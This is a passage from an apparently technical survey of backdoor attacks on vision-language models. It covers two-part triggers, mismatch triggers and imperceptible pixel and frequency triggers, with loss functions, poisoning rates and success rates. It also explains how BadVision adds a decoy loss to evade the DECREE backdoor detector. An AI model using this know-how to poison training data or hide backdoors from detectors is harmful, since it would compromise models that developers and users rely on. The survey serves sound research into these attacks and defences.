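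Negative examples were not enough with a plain patch. Patches of a single colour achieved an average ASR of up to 80.1%, but the word alone still produced "wallet" for almost 30% of questions. The patch alone did so less than 0.3% of the time. Walmer and colleagues suspected that the detector distorted the patch or dropped it altogether, which would make a fully triggered example look much like one with only the word. They solved this by computing a patch *p* that the detector would report as a chosen object with a chosen attribute. For the *N* boxes that the detector draws on a patched image, the objective is:

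$$\min_p\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(o_i,\,o^*) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(a_i,\,a^*)\Big]$$

Here $o_i$ and $a_i$ are the detector's predictions of the object and attribute in box *i*, $o^*$ and $a^*$ are the attacker's choices, and CE (cross-entropy) is small when a prediction matches the choice. The best patch was computed to make the detector predict purple flowers. With this patch, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time when the patch and the trigger word appeared together, and 1.1% of the time when the word appeared alone. A cut-out photograph of real flowers did not have the same effect, and such cut-outs often did worse than a plain coloured square.

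VL-Trojan later used the same remedy against a frozen CLIP encoder, but it matters even more with a split trigger. A faint image part lowers the success rate and also makes the backdoor fire on the word alone, which the split was meant to prevent. The effect was strongest when little of the data was poisoned. At a total poisoning rate of 0.1%, the computed patch succeeded 91.1% of the time with the full trigger and 1.3% with the word alone, whereas the best plain patch succeeded 66.7% and 45.1% of the time.

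### Composite backdoors and the price of negative examples

Huang and colleagues generalised the method in their Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA), which allows a trigger with any number of parts, each in its own component of the prompt. Write *p* for a clean prompt with normal reply *y*, $p_+$ for the prompt with every part of the trigger, and $p_-$ for the prompt with only some of them. The training loss has three terms:

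$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{D_{\text{clean}}}\ell\big(f_\theta(p),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{D_+}\ell\big(f_\theta(p_+),\,y'\big)\;+\;\sum_{D_-}\ell\big(f_\theta(p_-),\,y\big)$$

The first two terms are the usual backdoor loss, with target output *y′*, and the last one covers the negative examples.

The number of different incomplete triggers grows quickly with the number of parts. Each of *n* parts is either present or absent, which gives $2^n$ combinations. Excluding the clean prompt, which has no parts, and the full trigger, which has all of them, leaves $2^n-2$ kinds of negative example. A trigger with an image part and a text part therefore needs two kinds, a three-part trigger needs six, and a four-part trigger needs fourteen.

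If the attacker makes as many examples of each negative kind as of the full trigger, an *n*-part trigger with a stated poisoning rate *r* requires altered examples equal to $r(2^n-1)$ times the size of the original dataset. Huang and colleagues used 80,000 examples and a rate of 10% in their image tests, so the 30% mentioned earlier comes to 8,000 examples with the full trigger and 16,000 negative ones. A three-part trigger would need 56,000, or 70%, and a four-part trigger 120,000, more than the dataset itself. Even a two-part trigger at this rate is hard for an attacker who can only slip examples into a shared dataset.

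Using fewer negative examples can let one part of the trigger activate the backdoor alone. In a text-only test on GPT-J-6B at a stated poisoning rate of 3%, Huang and colleagues halved the number of negative examples, and the success rate of the instruction word alone rose from 3.44% to 35.11%. Not all attacks use equal numbers of full-trigger and negative examples. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models whose trigger has a "state" part and an image part. On average, 58% of the frames in a poisoned episode have the full trigger, 21% have only the state part, and 21% have only the image part. Frames with only one part keep the original action.

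Too much negative data can also weaken the backdoor. Two-word triggers need extra negative examples because both words can appear in the wrong component. In the text-only tests, negative examples outnumbered full triggers five to one. When the stated rate rose from 3% to 5%, the ASR fell from 94.47% to 76.70% on BLOOM-7B and from 96.53% to 50.27% on LLaMA-30B. At 10%, it was almost 100% on both. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had partly learned to reply normally whenever a trigger word appeared. With swings this large, a single ASR measured at a low rate is weak evidence of how well the attack works.

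The image tests used LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-13B with image adapters, trained on either visual questions from VQAv2 or LLaVA's instruction data. The trigger was a coloured patch in the centre of the image plus a common word anywhere in the instruction. At a stated poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rate was above 92% for both models on both datasets, the false trigger rate was below 10%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than 1.2 percentage points.

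The problem that Walmer and colleagues had met returned at lower poisoning rates. The word alone sometimes activated the backdoor on more than 60% of inputs, while the patch alone almost never did. Poisoning more of the data reduced this problem. When the stated rate rose from 1% to 5% on visual questions with LLaMA-7B, the success rate of the word alone fell from about 22% to 6.00%, and ASR reached 95.70%.

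### Two-part triggers in BackdoorVLM

*BackdoorVLM* tests the effect of negative examples more directly, because it includes the same attacks with and without them. It uses the set-up described earlier, with 200 fully triggered examples (about 1%). In the runs with negative examples, each of the 200 has two extra copies, one with only the text part of the trigger and one with only the image part.

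Without negative examples, the two-part triggers were in practice text triggers. When the target was a fixed refusal, the text part of VL-Trojan's trigger alone succeeded 100% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, as did the full trigger, while the image part alone never succeeded. The same was true on Qwen2.5-VL.

When LLaVA-1.5 was trained with negative examples, the text part of VL-Trojan's trigger succeeded on its own only 9.3% of the time, while the full trigger still succeeded 98.8% of the time. Results were worse for other triggers. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate of the text part alone, then that of the full trigger, after training with negative examples.

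| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, refusal | LLaVA-1.5, different picture | Qwen2.5-VL, refusal | Qwen2.5-VL, different picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word and a plain noise patch | 79.1% / 81.7% | 45.9% / 49.6% | 9.8% / 93.6% | 8.8% / 84.7% |
| VL-Trojan | 9.3% / 98.8% | 26.8% / 77.8% | 5.8% / 98.4% | 0.2% / 92.7% |
| MABA, simplified | 80.0% / 92.8% | 19.2% / 57.0% | 7.3% / 100.0% | 4.0% / 94.6% |
| Dual-Key, adapted to CLIP | not tested | 43.4% / 55.5% | not tested | 3.1% / 95.7% |

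The gap between the two numbers in a cell shows how much the image part contributes. For the plain patch on LLaVA-1.5, the gap is less than four points, so the model was still reacting to the word and hardly at all to the patch. The previous section's calculation for indistinguishable examples may explain this. If the patch leaves almost no trace in the features, the training data contains 200 examples that pair the word with the target and 200 seemingly identical ones that pair it with a normal reply. The model should then learn to produce the target about half the time, with or without the patch. The measured rates are not exactly one half, but they are nearly equal within each pair.

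On Qwen2.5-VL, the plain patch did become part of the trigger. This is surprising, because when the patch alone was the trigger, at the same 1% rate, it produced the refusal for only 5.2% of inputs. The negative examples may have made the patch easier to learn. Each fully triggered example had a copy with the same photograph and word but no patch, and a different response, so only the patch could explain the difference.

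Qwen2.5-VL did not always do better than LLaVA-1.5. When the target was an unwanted sentence after a correct answer, VL-Trojan's text part alone succeeded 22.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and the full trigger 66.8%, compared with 0.2% and 96.8% on LLaVA-1.5. Swapping one object's name for another was hard on both models, and with negative examples no full trigger succeeded more than 62.6% of the time.

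*BackdoorVLM* concludes that text still dominates with negative examples, because the text part alone succeeds more often than the image part alone. This is true of most of the results, but the conclusion understates how much the negative examples made triggers depend on the image. One trigger worked 98.4% of the time when complete and 5.8% of the time with only its text part. However, the full trigger usually worked less often than it had without negative examples.

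### Why the text part dominates

As with single triggers, part of the explanation is that a frozen encoder or detector may weaken a patch before it reaches the layers that the victim trains. Wang and colleagues also make this point in *Under the Skin*. The better results with computed patches support this explanation, because these patches make the image signal clearer and change little else.

But a weak signal is not the whole story, since an image trigger that a model can learn on its own may still lose to a word. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, demonstrated this on InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. Trained with image triggers alone, it produced the attacker's picture for 61% to 78% of triggered inputs, compared with 99.6% for text triggers. They then trained it with both and measured how much credit each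 part deserved. Let $v(S)$ be how much closer the output is to the attacker's picture than to the normal one when the parts in *S* are present. The image part's credit is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the text part:

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{image})-v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{text})\big]$$

Suppose *v* is −0.50 with no trigger, −0.50 with only the image part, 0.45 with only the text part and 0.46 with both. The image part gets a credit of 0.005 and the text part 0.955. These numbers are invented, but the measured credits were similar. When the image part was a white square and 5% of the data was poisoned with both parts together, the image part got 0.0045 and the text part 0.9532.

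In a further experiment, the researchers added examples that paired the image part alone with the attacker's target picture, which trained the model directly to respond to it. At the same 5% rate per group, the white square's credit was still only 0.006. An eyeglasses trigger had credits of 0.11 to 0.14, still far below those of the text part paired with it. InstructPix2Pix generates pictures, so these results may not apply exactly to models that write text.

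The researchers suggest that the text trigger gives a stronger and more consistent learning signal, so training lowers the loss through the word and neglects the image. The loss used for LVLMs makes this plausible. For each token, the push towards the correct answer is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. Once the word alone has raised the target's probability to 0.99, a poisoned example exerts only a hundredth of the maximum push, so it teaches the model little about the patch. Consistent with this, *BackdoorVLM* reports that the attack with a word and a plain patch succeeded almost every time after one epoch on nearly all targets, while the success rate of the patch alone stayed close to zero in up to five epochs of training.

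A model can also learn to respond to only one part of a trigger when both parts are words. Huang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on two-word triggers without negative examples, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The attack then succeeded 99.96% of the time with only the word in the message, and 1.86% of the time with only the word in the instruction. A model that can fit its training data using one part of a trigger will often ignore the other, whatever type of input each part is in. LVLMs usually rely on the text part because it is easier to learn.

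Text triggers can also work on robot-control models, even though these models depend heavily on what the camera sees. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on robot models, reports average success rates of 66.68% for a text trigger, 46.21% for an image trigger and 58.40% for both together, so adding the image part to the text trigger made the attack weaker. *FlowHijack* (2026) concludes that a text trigger would probably fail on such models, because adding related text to an instruction, or leaving out a noun, hardly affected what a clean robot model called π0 did. However, a model that ignores small changes in wording can still learn to react to a trigger word if its training data rewards this. The two papers study different attacks, but *AttackVLA*'s results are the better guide because they come from models trained on triggers.

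### A mismatch as the trigger

All the triggers so far combine a fixed pattern with a fixed word or style of text, so a model can learn only one of them as a shortcut. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses neither. The trigger in its attack, BadSem, is a mismatch between the question and the picture. One example is a photograph of a cat in a green tie. If a user asks what colour tie the cat is wearing, the backdoored LLaVA answers "green". If the user asks about the dog's tie, it gives the attacker's target word, although neither the photograph nor the word "dog" is suspicious by itself. A clean model asked the same question still answers "green".

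To build the poisoned examples, Zhong and colleagues started from ordinary questions that mention a colour or a common animal, vehicle or food. In the text version of the attack, they replaced that word with another from the same category. In the image version, they kept the question and edited the picture, either recolouring the object or replacing it. Some changes don't produce a mismatch, since a photograph with a red bus may also contain a blue one. They therefore used three vision-language models to check whether the thing named in the question was visible, and kept an example only if at least two of the answers were no.

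The attacker needs no access to the victim's encoder or training process. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL with LoRA on 5,000 clean questions and 250 poisoned ones. On the VQAv2 and GQA question datasets, the text version succeeded at least 99.2% of the time on every model, and the image version succeeded 91.0% to 98.6% of the time.

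The paper counts successes generously, which raises these rates. Each test question comes with several possible mismatches, and the attack counts as successful if any one of them produces the target word. If a question had three mismatches that each independently worked 70% of the time, the measured success rate would be 97.3%. The paper also has a stricter measure that counts every attempt separately, but the main results do not use it.

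Results varied more with less poison. With 50 poisoned examples (1%), the text version succeeded between 82.2% and 99.7% of the time on Llama-3.2-Vision and Qwen2-VL-7B, and the image version between 43.7% and 88.5%. The attack can also be unstable. On VQAv2, the text version with swapped objects succeeded 94.9% of the time on Qwen2-VL-7B with 50 poisoned examples among 5,000 clean ones, but only 35.9% of the time with 150 among 3,000. The paper describes most versions as already strong with small datasets and does not explain this exception.

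In BadSem, matching pairs serve as negative examples. Training must include questions about red buses paired with photographs of red buses, or the model may learn to give the target word whenever a question mentions a colour. The clean data already contains some matching pairs, but not always enough. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the version that changes colours in the image made LLaVA-1.5 give the target word for 6.8% of colour questions that did match the picture. In a separate test at 3%, adding more matching examples cut LLaVA's false trigger rate from over 4% to below 0.5%. One matching example for every two poisoned ones brought most of the benefit, a much lower ratio than CBA uses. The attack still succeeded more than 85% of the time.

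Further tests suggest that the models do learn to compare the question with the picture. Models trained on photographs with swapped objects also gave the target word for 93% to almost 100% of questions when the photograph was unedited and the mismatch came only from the question, so they cannot have been reacting merely to traces of the editing software. However, the models apparently learned to detect only the kind of mismatch they were trained on. Backdoors trained on colour mismatches rarely responded to object mismatches, or the reverse, with success rates between about 1% and 21%.

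BadSem also gives up the advantage that first motivated split triggers, because people often describe pictures wrongly and can set off the backdoor by accident. Zhong and colleagues mention children who call every tablet an iPad and colour-blind users who name the wrong colour, and present these mistakes as ways for the backdoor to activate without the attacker being there. The same mistakes would also expose the backdoor, and a tester could find it by asking about objects that are not in the picture. BadSem suits an attacker who wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor, but a rare word and a computed patch work better for one who wants to choose when to attack.

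## Image triggers that people cannot see

A computed patch lets an attacker choose when to attack, but anyone who looks at the picture can see it. An imperceptible trigger instead changes many pixels slightly. Older triggers of this kind, such as SIG and FTrojan, mostly failed on LVLMs at low poisoning rates. Newer designs do better by preparing part of the model to respond to the trigger. BadVision alters the vision encoder, FreqDoor trains the connector to react to a signal in the image's frequencies, and a "programmable" backdoor teaches the model a rule that faint noise can later exploit.

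### Small changes that add up

The perturbation budget *ε* is the largest change that the attacker allows to any pixel value. A colour picture has three values per pixel, each between 0 and 255. The most common budget is 8, written as 8/255, which lets a value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108.

An encoder can react strongly to such small changes because it adds up so many of them. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels, which has 338,688 values. As a simplification, suppose that one feature is a weighted sum of these values, and that the weights all have the same size *w* but some are negative. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 8 mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the feature by about 8*w* × √338,688, or 4,700*w*. If the noise instead goes up wherever the weight is positive and down wherever it is negative, nothing cancels and the feature shifts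 by 8*w* × 338,688, which is 582 times as far. Both kinds of noise may look like the same faint grain to a person.

For small changes, a real encoder behaves roughly like a weighted sum, so an attacker who has the encoder can calculate which way to move each value. Text gives the attacker less freedom because words can't be changed by such small amounts. Ye and colleagues describe the continuous, high-dimensional image input as a weak link in LVLMs for this reason.

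### Pixel error and what people notice

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how far a changed picture is from the original, using the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixel values:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

If every pixel value changes by 8, the mean squared error (MSE) is 64 and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 log₁₀(65,025/64), or about 30 decibels (dB). If every value changes by 16, the PSNR is about 24 dB. Smaller changes give a higher PSNR, so a budget that limits each change to 8 guarantees a PSNR of at least 30 dB.

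PSNR does not depend on where the changes are or what pattern they form. Brightening a whole picture by 8 levels gives 30 dB, as does adding grain that shifts each pixel up or down by 8 levels, or painting a white square 11 pixels wide on a black picture of 336 by 336 pixels. A viewer would probably miss the brightening but would easily see the square.

Other measures try to come closer to human vision. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network and compares the features. Zhang and Isola (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, calibrated such features on a large collection of human judgements and found that they matched people's views of similarity much better than PSNR or SSIM did. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022), a survey, gives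 the formula as:

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot(F^{\,l}_{hw}-F^{\,l}_{0,hw})\big\|_2^2$$

Here $F^{\,l}_{hw}$ and $F^{\,l}_{0,hw}$ are the two pictures' features at position (*h*, *w*) in layer *l*, which has $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions. The weights $w_l$ set how much each kind of feature counts. A score of 0 means the features are identical.

In *RAID* (2025), a set of perturbed pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the average LPIPS was 0.09 at a budget of 8, 0.24 at 16 and 0.40 at 32. SSIM fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and then 0.47 at the same budgets. *RAID* does not call even the smallest of these changes imperceptible, because a low LPIPS score shows only that the measured distortion is low. LPIPS is also a weak measure here because it relies on a neural network, and the attacker's noise is designed to mislead neural networks.

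The share of altered pictures that people detect varies widely between studies, even at the same budget. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers labelled 50 pictures, half of them altered, and caught 27.4% of the altered ones at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers who compared original and altered photographs of faces identified the altered one 60.8% of the time at a budget of 8 and 88.3% at 16, but did no better than chance at 4. Viewers in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) spotted over 80% of altered pictures at a budget of 8. These studies used different pictures and tasks, and detection rates also depend on how readily viewers flag clean pictures.

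How visible the noise is also depends on the method used to compute it. In a second test in *Pushing the Frontier*, viewers saw 40 pictures, all altered with a budget of 16 by one of four methods. Viewers were told that exactly half were altered, and they picked 84% of the pictures made by one method and only about 30% of those made by each of two others. Because they had to choose 20 pictures, these figures measure only how visible the methods' changes are relative to each other.

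A change can also affect people who do not recognise it as tampering. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that perturbations designed to fool neural networks also sway human perception. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), some changes within a budget of 8 altered what small photographs seemed to show. None of these studies tested backdoor triggers, and the papers on BadVision, FreqDoor and the programmable backdoor do not test whether people notice theirs. Their claims that the triggers are imperceptible rest on a pixel budget, a similarity score or example pictures.

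### Moving the features to a chosen point

To compute a hidden trigger *δ*, the attacker picks a point *v\** among the encoder's possible features and tries to move every triggered picture towards it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(f(I_i+\delta),\,v^*\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |\delta_j|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every pixel value } j$$

Here *f* is the encoder, $I_1$ to $I_N$ are sample pictures and *d* is a distance, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The attacker calculates how each pixel value affects the distance, shifts all the values slightly in the direction that reduces it, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. VL-Trojan's patch mainly pushed features away from their original position. This objective also moves them toward a chosen target, so the attacker can influence what the model describes. If *v\** comes from a photograph of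 a cat, a language model that receives features close to *v\** will tend to describe a cat.

One noise pattern that works on every picture is much harder to find than noise made for a single picture. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, computed such a pattern for unaltered encoders with a noise budget of 8. On the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-1.5, it raised the average cosine similarity to the target from 0.29 to 0.56, and the model described the target for 10% to 53% of pictures, depending on the dataset. On EVA, the encoder of MiniGPT-4, it succeeded at most 3% of the time. Noise alone can therefore fail on most pictures, which gives the attacker a reason to change the model too.

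### BadVision and the altered encoder

Liu and Zhang's BadVision attack closes the remaining distance by altering the encoder. The attacker needs a public encoder and a set of photographs (5,000 in the main tests), but no knowledge of the LVLM that will use the encoder. The attacker then publishes the altered encoder, and developers who freeze it while building an LVLM leave the backdoor in place.

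The attacker first computes a trigger *Δ* on the clean encoder $f_0$, using the features of a target picture *I\** as the chosen point. With *Δ* fixed, the attacker trains a copy *f* of the encoder to minimise the sum of three terms:

$$L_e=-\frac1N\sum_i\cos\big(f(I_i+\Delta),f_0(I^*)\big)$$

$$L_u=-\frac1N\sum_i\cos\big(f(I_i),f_0(I_i)\big)$$

$$L_f=-\frac1N\sum_i\cos\big(f(I_i+\delta),f_0(I_i+\delta)\big)$$

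$L_e$ moves the features of triggered pictures the rest of the way to the target, and $L_u$ keeps the features of clean pictures where they were. A backdoored encoder tends to become oversensitive, so that other faint patterns also give unrelated pictures similar features. DECREE, a backdoor detector for encoders, searches for such patterns. During training, the attacker repeatedly computes one of these patterns, *δ*, as a decoy and uses $L_f$ to train the encoder to respond to it as the clean encoder would. DECREE flags any encoder that scores below 0.1. On CLIP, adding $L_f$ raised the score from 0.051 to 0.220, close to the clean encoder's 0.223.

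Computing the trigger first leaves the encoder less to learn. For comparison, Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder, an older attack that trains the encoder to react to a fixed white square, and gave the square the same total pixel change as their own trigger. On LLaVA-1.5, this attack succeeded only 2.2% of the time on average, and the model's CIDEr captioning score on clean COCO pictures fell from 91.2 to 3.5. The white square worked on MiniGPT-4, but DECREE detected it.

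BadVision's success rate was 100% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 98% to 99% on MiniGPT-4, across five datasets. A caption counted as a success if it mentioned the main content of the target picture. On clean pictures, LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO fell to 86.6, while its accuracy on VQAv2 barely changed (78.4%, from 78.5%). With the trigger, VQAv2 accuracy fell to 35.1%. Yes-or-no questions, which made up over a third of the total, inflated that figure because guessing gets about half of them right. On open-ended questions, accuracy was only 14.7%.

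Because the language model receives the features of a different picture, it can stay fluent and consistent through a whole conversation. Given a picture of traffic stopped at a red light, LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly answered that the driver had to slow down. With the trigger added, it described a clear, tree-lined road and answered that the driver could keep going. This model uses the same encoder as the smaller one, so Liu and Zhang did not need to train the backdoor again. Fine-tuning the encoder on 30,000 clean pictures did little to remove the backdoor, leaving an average attack success rate of 94.2%.

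BadVision did less well in an independent test. In *BackdoorVLM*, it made LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the target picture, the Mona Lisa, only 52.7% of the time, compared with 85.6% for ordinary poisoned fine-tuning of the encoder. According to the paper, all methods used the same image trigger, and this comparison used a visible noise patch. If that included BadVision, it was tested without the computed trigger its design depends on. In Liu and Zhang's own tests on CLIP, triggered pictures had a similarity to the target of 0.81 with a computed trigger but only 0.66 without one.

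### FreqDoor and the image's frequencies

FreqDoor leaves the encoder alone and hides a fixed signal in the picture. A Fourier transform splits a picture into wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. The phases carry most of a picture's layout. Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, keep the phases of the clean picture and mix in some of the amplitudes of another picture:

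$$\tilde A=(1-M)\odot A_c+M\odot\big[(1-a)A_c+a\,A_s\big]$$

$A_c$ and $A_s$ are the amplitudes of the clean picture and the trigger source, and *M* selects which frequencies to mix. The formula mixes amplitudes the same way the blended trigger mixes pixels. With the default *a* = 0.15, a selected wave with amplitude 100 in the clean picture and 300 in the source gets amplitude 130. An inverse Fourier transform turns the waves back into a picture.

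The FreqDoor attacker knows the model's parameters and runs the training. Prodhan and colleagues trained only the connector, on data in which 40% of the examples were poisoned. The target output was a normal reply with an inserted phrase, so they added a loss term that rewards predicted words close in meaning to the correct ones. These are the success rates:

| Model | Flickr8k captions | COCO captions | VQAv2 questions | OK-VQA questions |
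|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA (Qwen version) | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% |

The trigger is less faint than the paper's description of it as visually imperceptible suggests. Its PSNR at the default strength is 27.7 dB, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 10.5, which exceeds a budget of 8. But its SSIM of 0.90 is better than the 0.85 that *RAID* reports for noise with that budget. The two scores come from different sets of pictures, but broad waves plausibly disturb edges and texture less than noise does, which is one reason to distrust any single measure.

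Weaker triggers worked much less often. Prodhan and colleagues kept the backdoored models fixed and varied the trigger's strength. At *a* = 0.05, with a PSNR of about 33 dB, the ASR ranged from 20.4% to 31.6% across the three models. At *a* = 0.25 (24 dB), the ASR was 55.2% on LLaVA and above 90% on the other two.

They also tried restricting the trigger to one band of frequencies. Triggers using only low frequencies succeeded 50% to 56% of the time, while those using only middle or high frequencies succeeded at most 4% of the time. They conclude that the backdoor responds mainly to low frequencies. But the low-frequency change was much stronger, at 29 dB compared with 46 and 48 dB for the other bands, so strength alone might explain much of the difference.

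### Why earlier frequency triggers failed

*BackdoorVLM* attributes SIG's poor results to the models' robustness to frequency triggers, which seems to contradict FreqDoor's success. The attacks took place under very different conditions:

| Trigger and model | Attacker controls | Parts trained | Poisoned share | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG and FTrojan, OpenFlamingo | Training examples | Connecting layers | 0.5% | Below 1% (COCO captions) |
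| SIG, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Training examples | Connector and language model | About 1% | 0% (fixed refusal) |
| SIG, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Training examples | Connector and language model | About 5% | 98.8% (fixed refusal) |
| FreqDoor, three models | The whole training process | Connector | 40% | 54.5% to 99.8% (captions) |

SIG and FTrojan failed on OpenFlamingo when Liang and colleagues tested them, but SIG worked on the same model with more poisoned data. The amount of poisoned data best explains the difference, and LVLMs are not immune to frequency triggers. FreqDoor succeeded while training only the connector, much as Liang and colleagues did, so training more of the model cannot explain its success. All of these tests kept the encoder frozen.

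FreqDoor does not seem to have used a stronger signal either. *BackdoorVLM* set SIG's wave to an intensity of 40. If that is the height of the wave on the 0–255 scale, the PSNR is only about 19 dB, which means SIG changed the image much more than FreqDoor does. FreqDoor's extra loss term may have helped, but its purpose is to keep the rest of the reply accurate. Prodhan and colleagues report no tests with less poisoned data, so their results do not show that FreqDoor would work for someone who can add only 1% of a dataset.

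### A backdoor that the attacker can reprogram

The attacker in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* can only contribute training examples, but can choose new target captions after the victim has trained the model. Each poisoned example is a photograph with a small, visible picture pasted into the corner and a caption that describes only the small picture. A beach scene might have a pig in the corner and a caption about the pig. Because the small pictures vary, the model cannot fit them all by memorising one caption, so it learns to describe whatever is in the corner.

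A visible inset would give the attack away, and it also affects models without a backdoor. A clean model's captions matched the inset 43.3% of the time. At the time of the attack, the attacker therefore replaces the inset *t* with faint noise *δ* that has similar features:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_i\big\|\,g(I_i+\delta)-g(I_i\oplus t)\big\|_2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon$$

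Here ⊕ means pasting the inset into the corner, and the noise covers only that corner. The encoder *g* is a public surrogate, so the attacker does not need the victim's model. For a new caption, the attacker finds or generates a picture that fits it and computes new noise, which takes about five minutes with 80 sample pictures.

The researchers fine-tuned three models using a clean set of 3,500 captioned pictures and insets of 64 by 64 pixels. They then tested them on photographs from Flickr8k with insets that had not appeared in training:

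| Trigger | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible inset | 92.0% | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| Noise, budget 8 | 69.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% |
| Noise, budget 16 | 86.0% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Computed patch without a budget | 87.7% | 84.3% | 85.7% |

An attack counted as successful if a sentence-comparison model gave the output and the target caption a similarity of at least 0.6. The same noise made a clean model produce the target less than 2% of the time. Smaller insets were less effective. At 32 by 32 pixels, noise with a budget of 8 succeeded 37.0% of the time on LLaVA-1.6.

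The researchers adapted two older attacks with several fixed targets, and both succeeded more than 97% of the time on trigger-caption pairs from training but never on new pairs. IAG, an older attack that generates triggers from text, succeeded at most 49.7% of the time on new pairs. In a more realistic test of the programmable backdoor, the researchers used an image generator to make a picture for each of 200 captions, then tried each resulting noise pattern on 20 photographs. The share of patterns that worked on at least 80% of the photographs was 78.5% with a budget of 16 and 29.0% with a budget of 8.

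The budget understates how much the picture changes, because the standard procedure also blurs the corner slightly before adding the noise. Blurring can change a pixel near a sharp edge by far more than 8. The attack depends heavily on the blur. For one fixed trigger with a budget of 8, computed from 80 pictures, the ASR was 92.2% with the blur and 42.3% without it. PSNR over the whole picture would also be misleading, because the corner makes up only about 8% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If every value in the corner moved by 16, the PSNR would be 24 dB within the corner but about 35 dB over the whole picture. The paper defines a success measure in which people judge whether the caption matches the target, not whether the noise is visible.

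Only the trigger at the time of use is hidden. The poisoned training examples contain visible insets and captions that don't describe the main picture, so someone who inspects the dataset could notice them. The researchers say that hiding the insets during training and keeping the original captions are open problems.

### Compression, blurring and resizing

JPEG compression discards fine detail, and blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. If one pixel value has gone up by 8 and the next has gone down by 8, their average is unchanged and that part of the trigger disappears. Broad waves should survive better. Prodhan and colleagues tested both kinds of processing on FreqDoor:

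| Model and dataset | Unprocessed | After JPEG compression | After blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, Flickr8k | 99.6% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| BLIP-2, COCO | 89.3% | 55.9% | 57.6% |
| InstructBLIP, Flickr8k | 99.8% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
| InstructBLIP, COCO | 83.6% | 59.1% | 75.4% |
| LLaVA, Flickr8k | 98.4% | 53.2% | 8.5% |
| LLaVA, COCO | 54.5% | 51.6% | 9.8% |

After compression, the attack still succeeded more than half the time in every case. Blurring nearly disabled the attack on LLaVA but not on the other models, and the paper does not explain the difference. Defenders cannot assume that processing that stops a trigger on one model will stop it on another.

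The programmable backdoor's noise is sensitive to changes such as resizing unless the attacker prepares for them. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* computes the noise over many randomly transformed copies of the sample pictures, so that it has to work on those too. With a budget of 16, this noise succeeded on 93.5% of unprocessed pictures, 86.8% of pictures shrunk and padded back to size, and 85.7% of flipped pictures. An ordinary patch backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to zero under either change. The paper gives no such results for noise with a budget of 8, which has less room for a robust signal.

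Liu and Zhang did not test BadVision against image processing. They acknowledge that pictures often change as they spread online, and that such changes may destroy the trigger.

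## Poisoned examples whose images and captions match

An attacker may need to hide the trigger from users of the finished model and the poisoned examples from anyone checking the dataset. A faint trigger helps only with the users. If a training example pairs a photograph of a dog with a sentence about a banana, a reader will notice the mismatch however well the trigger is hidden. Most of the data-level attacks described so far have this weakness.

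In clean-label poisoning, every image appears to match its text. Xu and colleagues contrast this with "dirty-label" poisoning, which uses mismatched pairs. They argue that matching pairs matter most in instruction tuning, because developers choose fine-tuning data more carefully than the scraped data used for pretraining.

A model can learn something false from captions that look correct to a person. A person checks a caption against the visible image, while the language model receives only the features that the encoder computes from the image. An attacker can change those features without visibly changing the image, so that the caption matches what a person sees but not the features the model receives.

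### How Shadowcast moves a name from one concept to another

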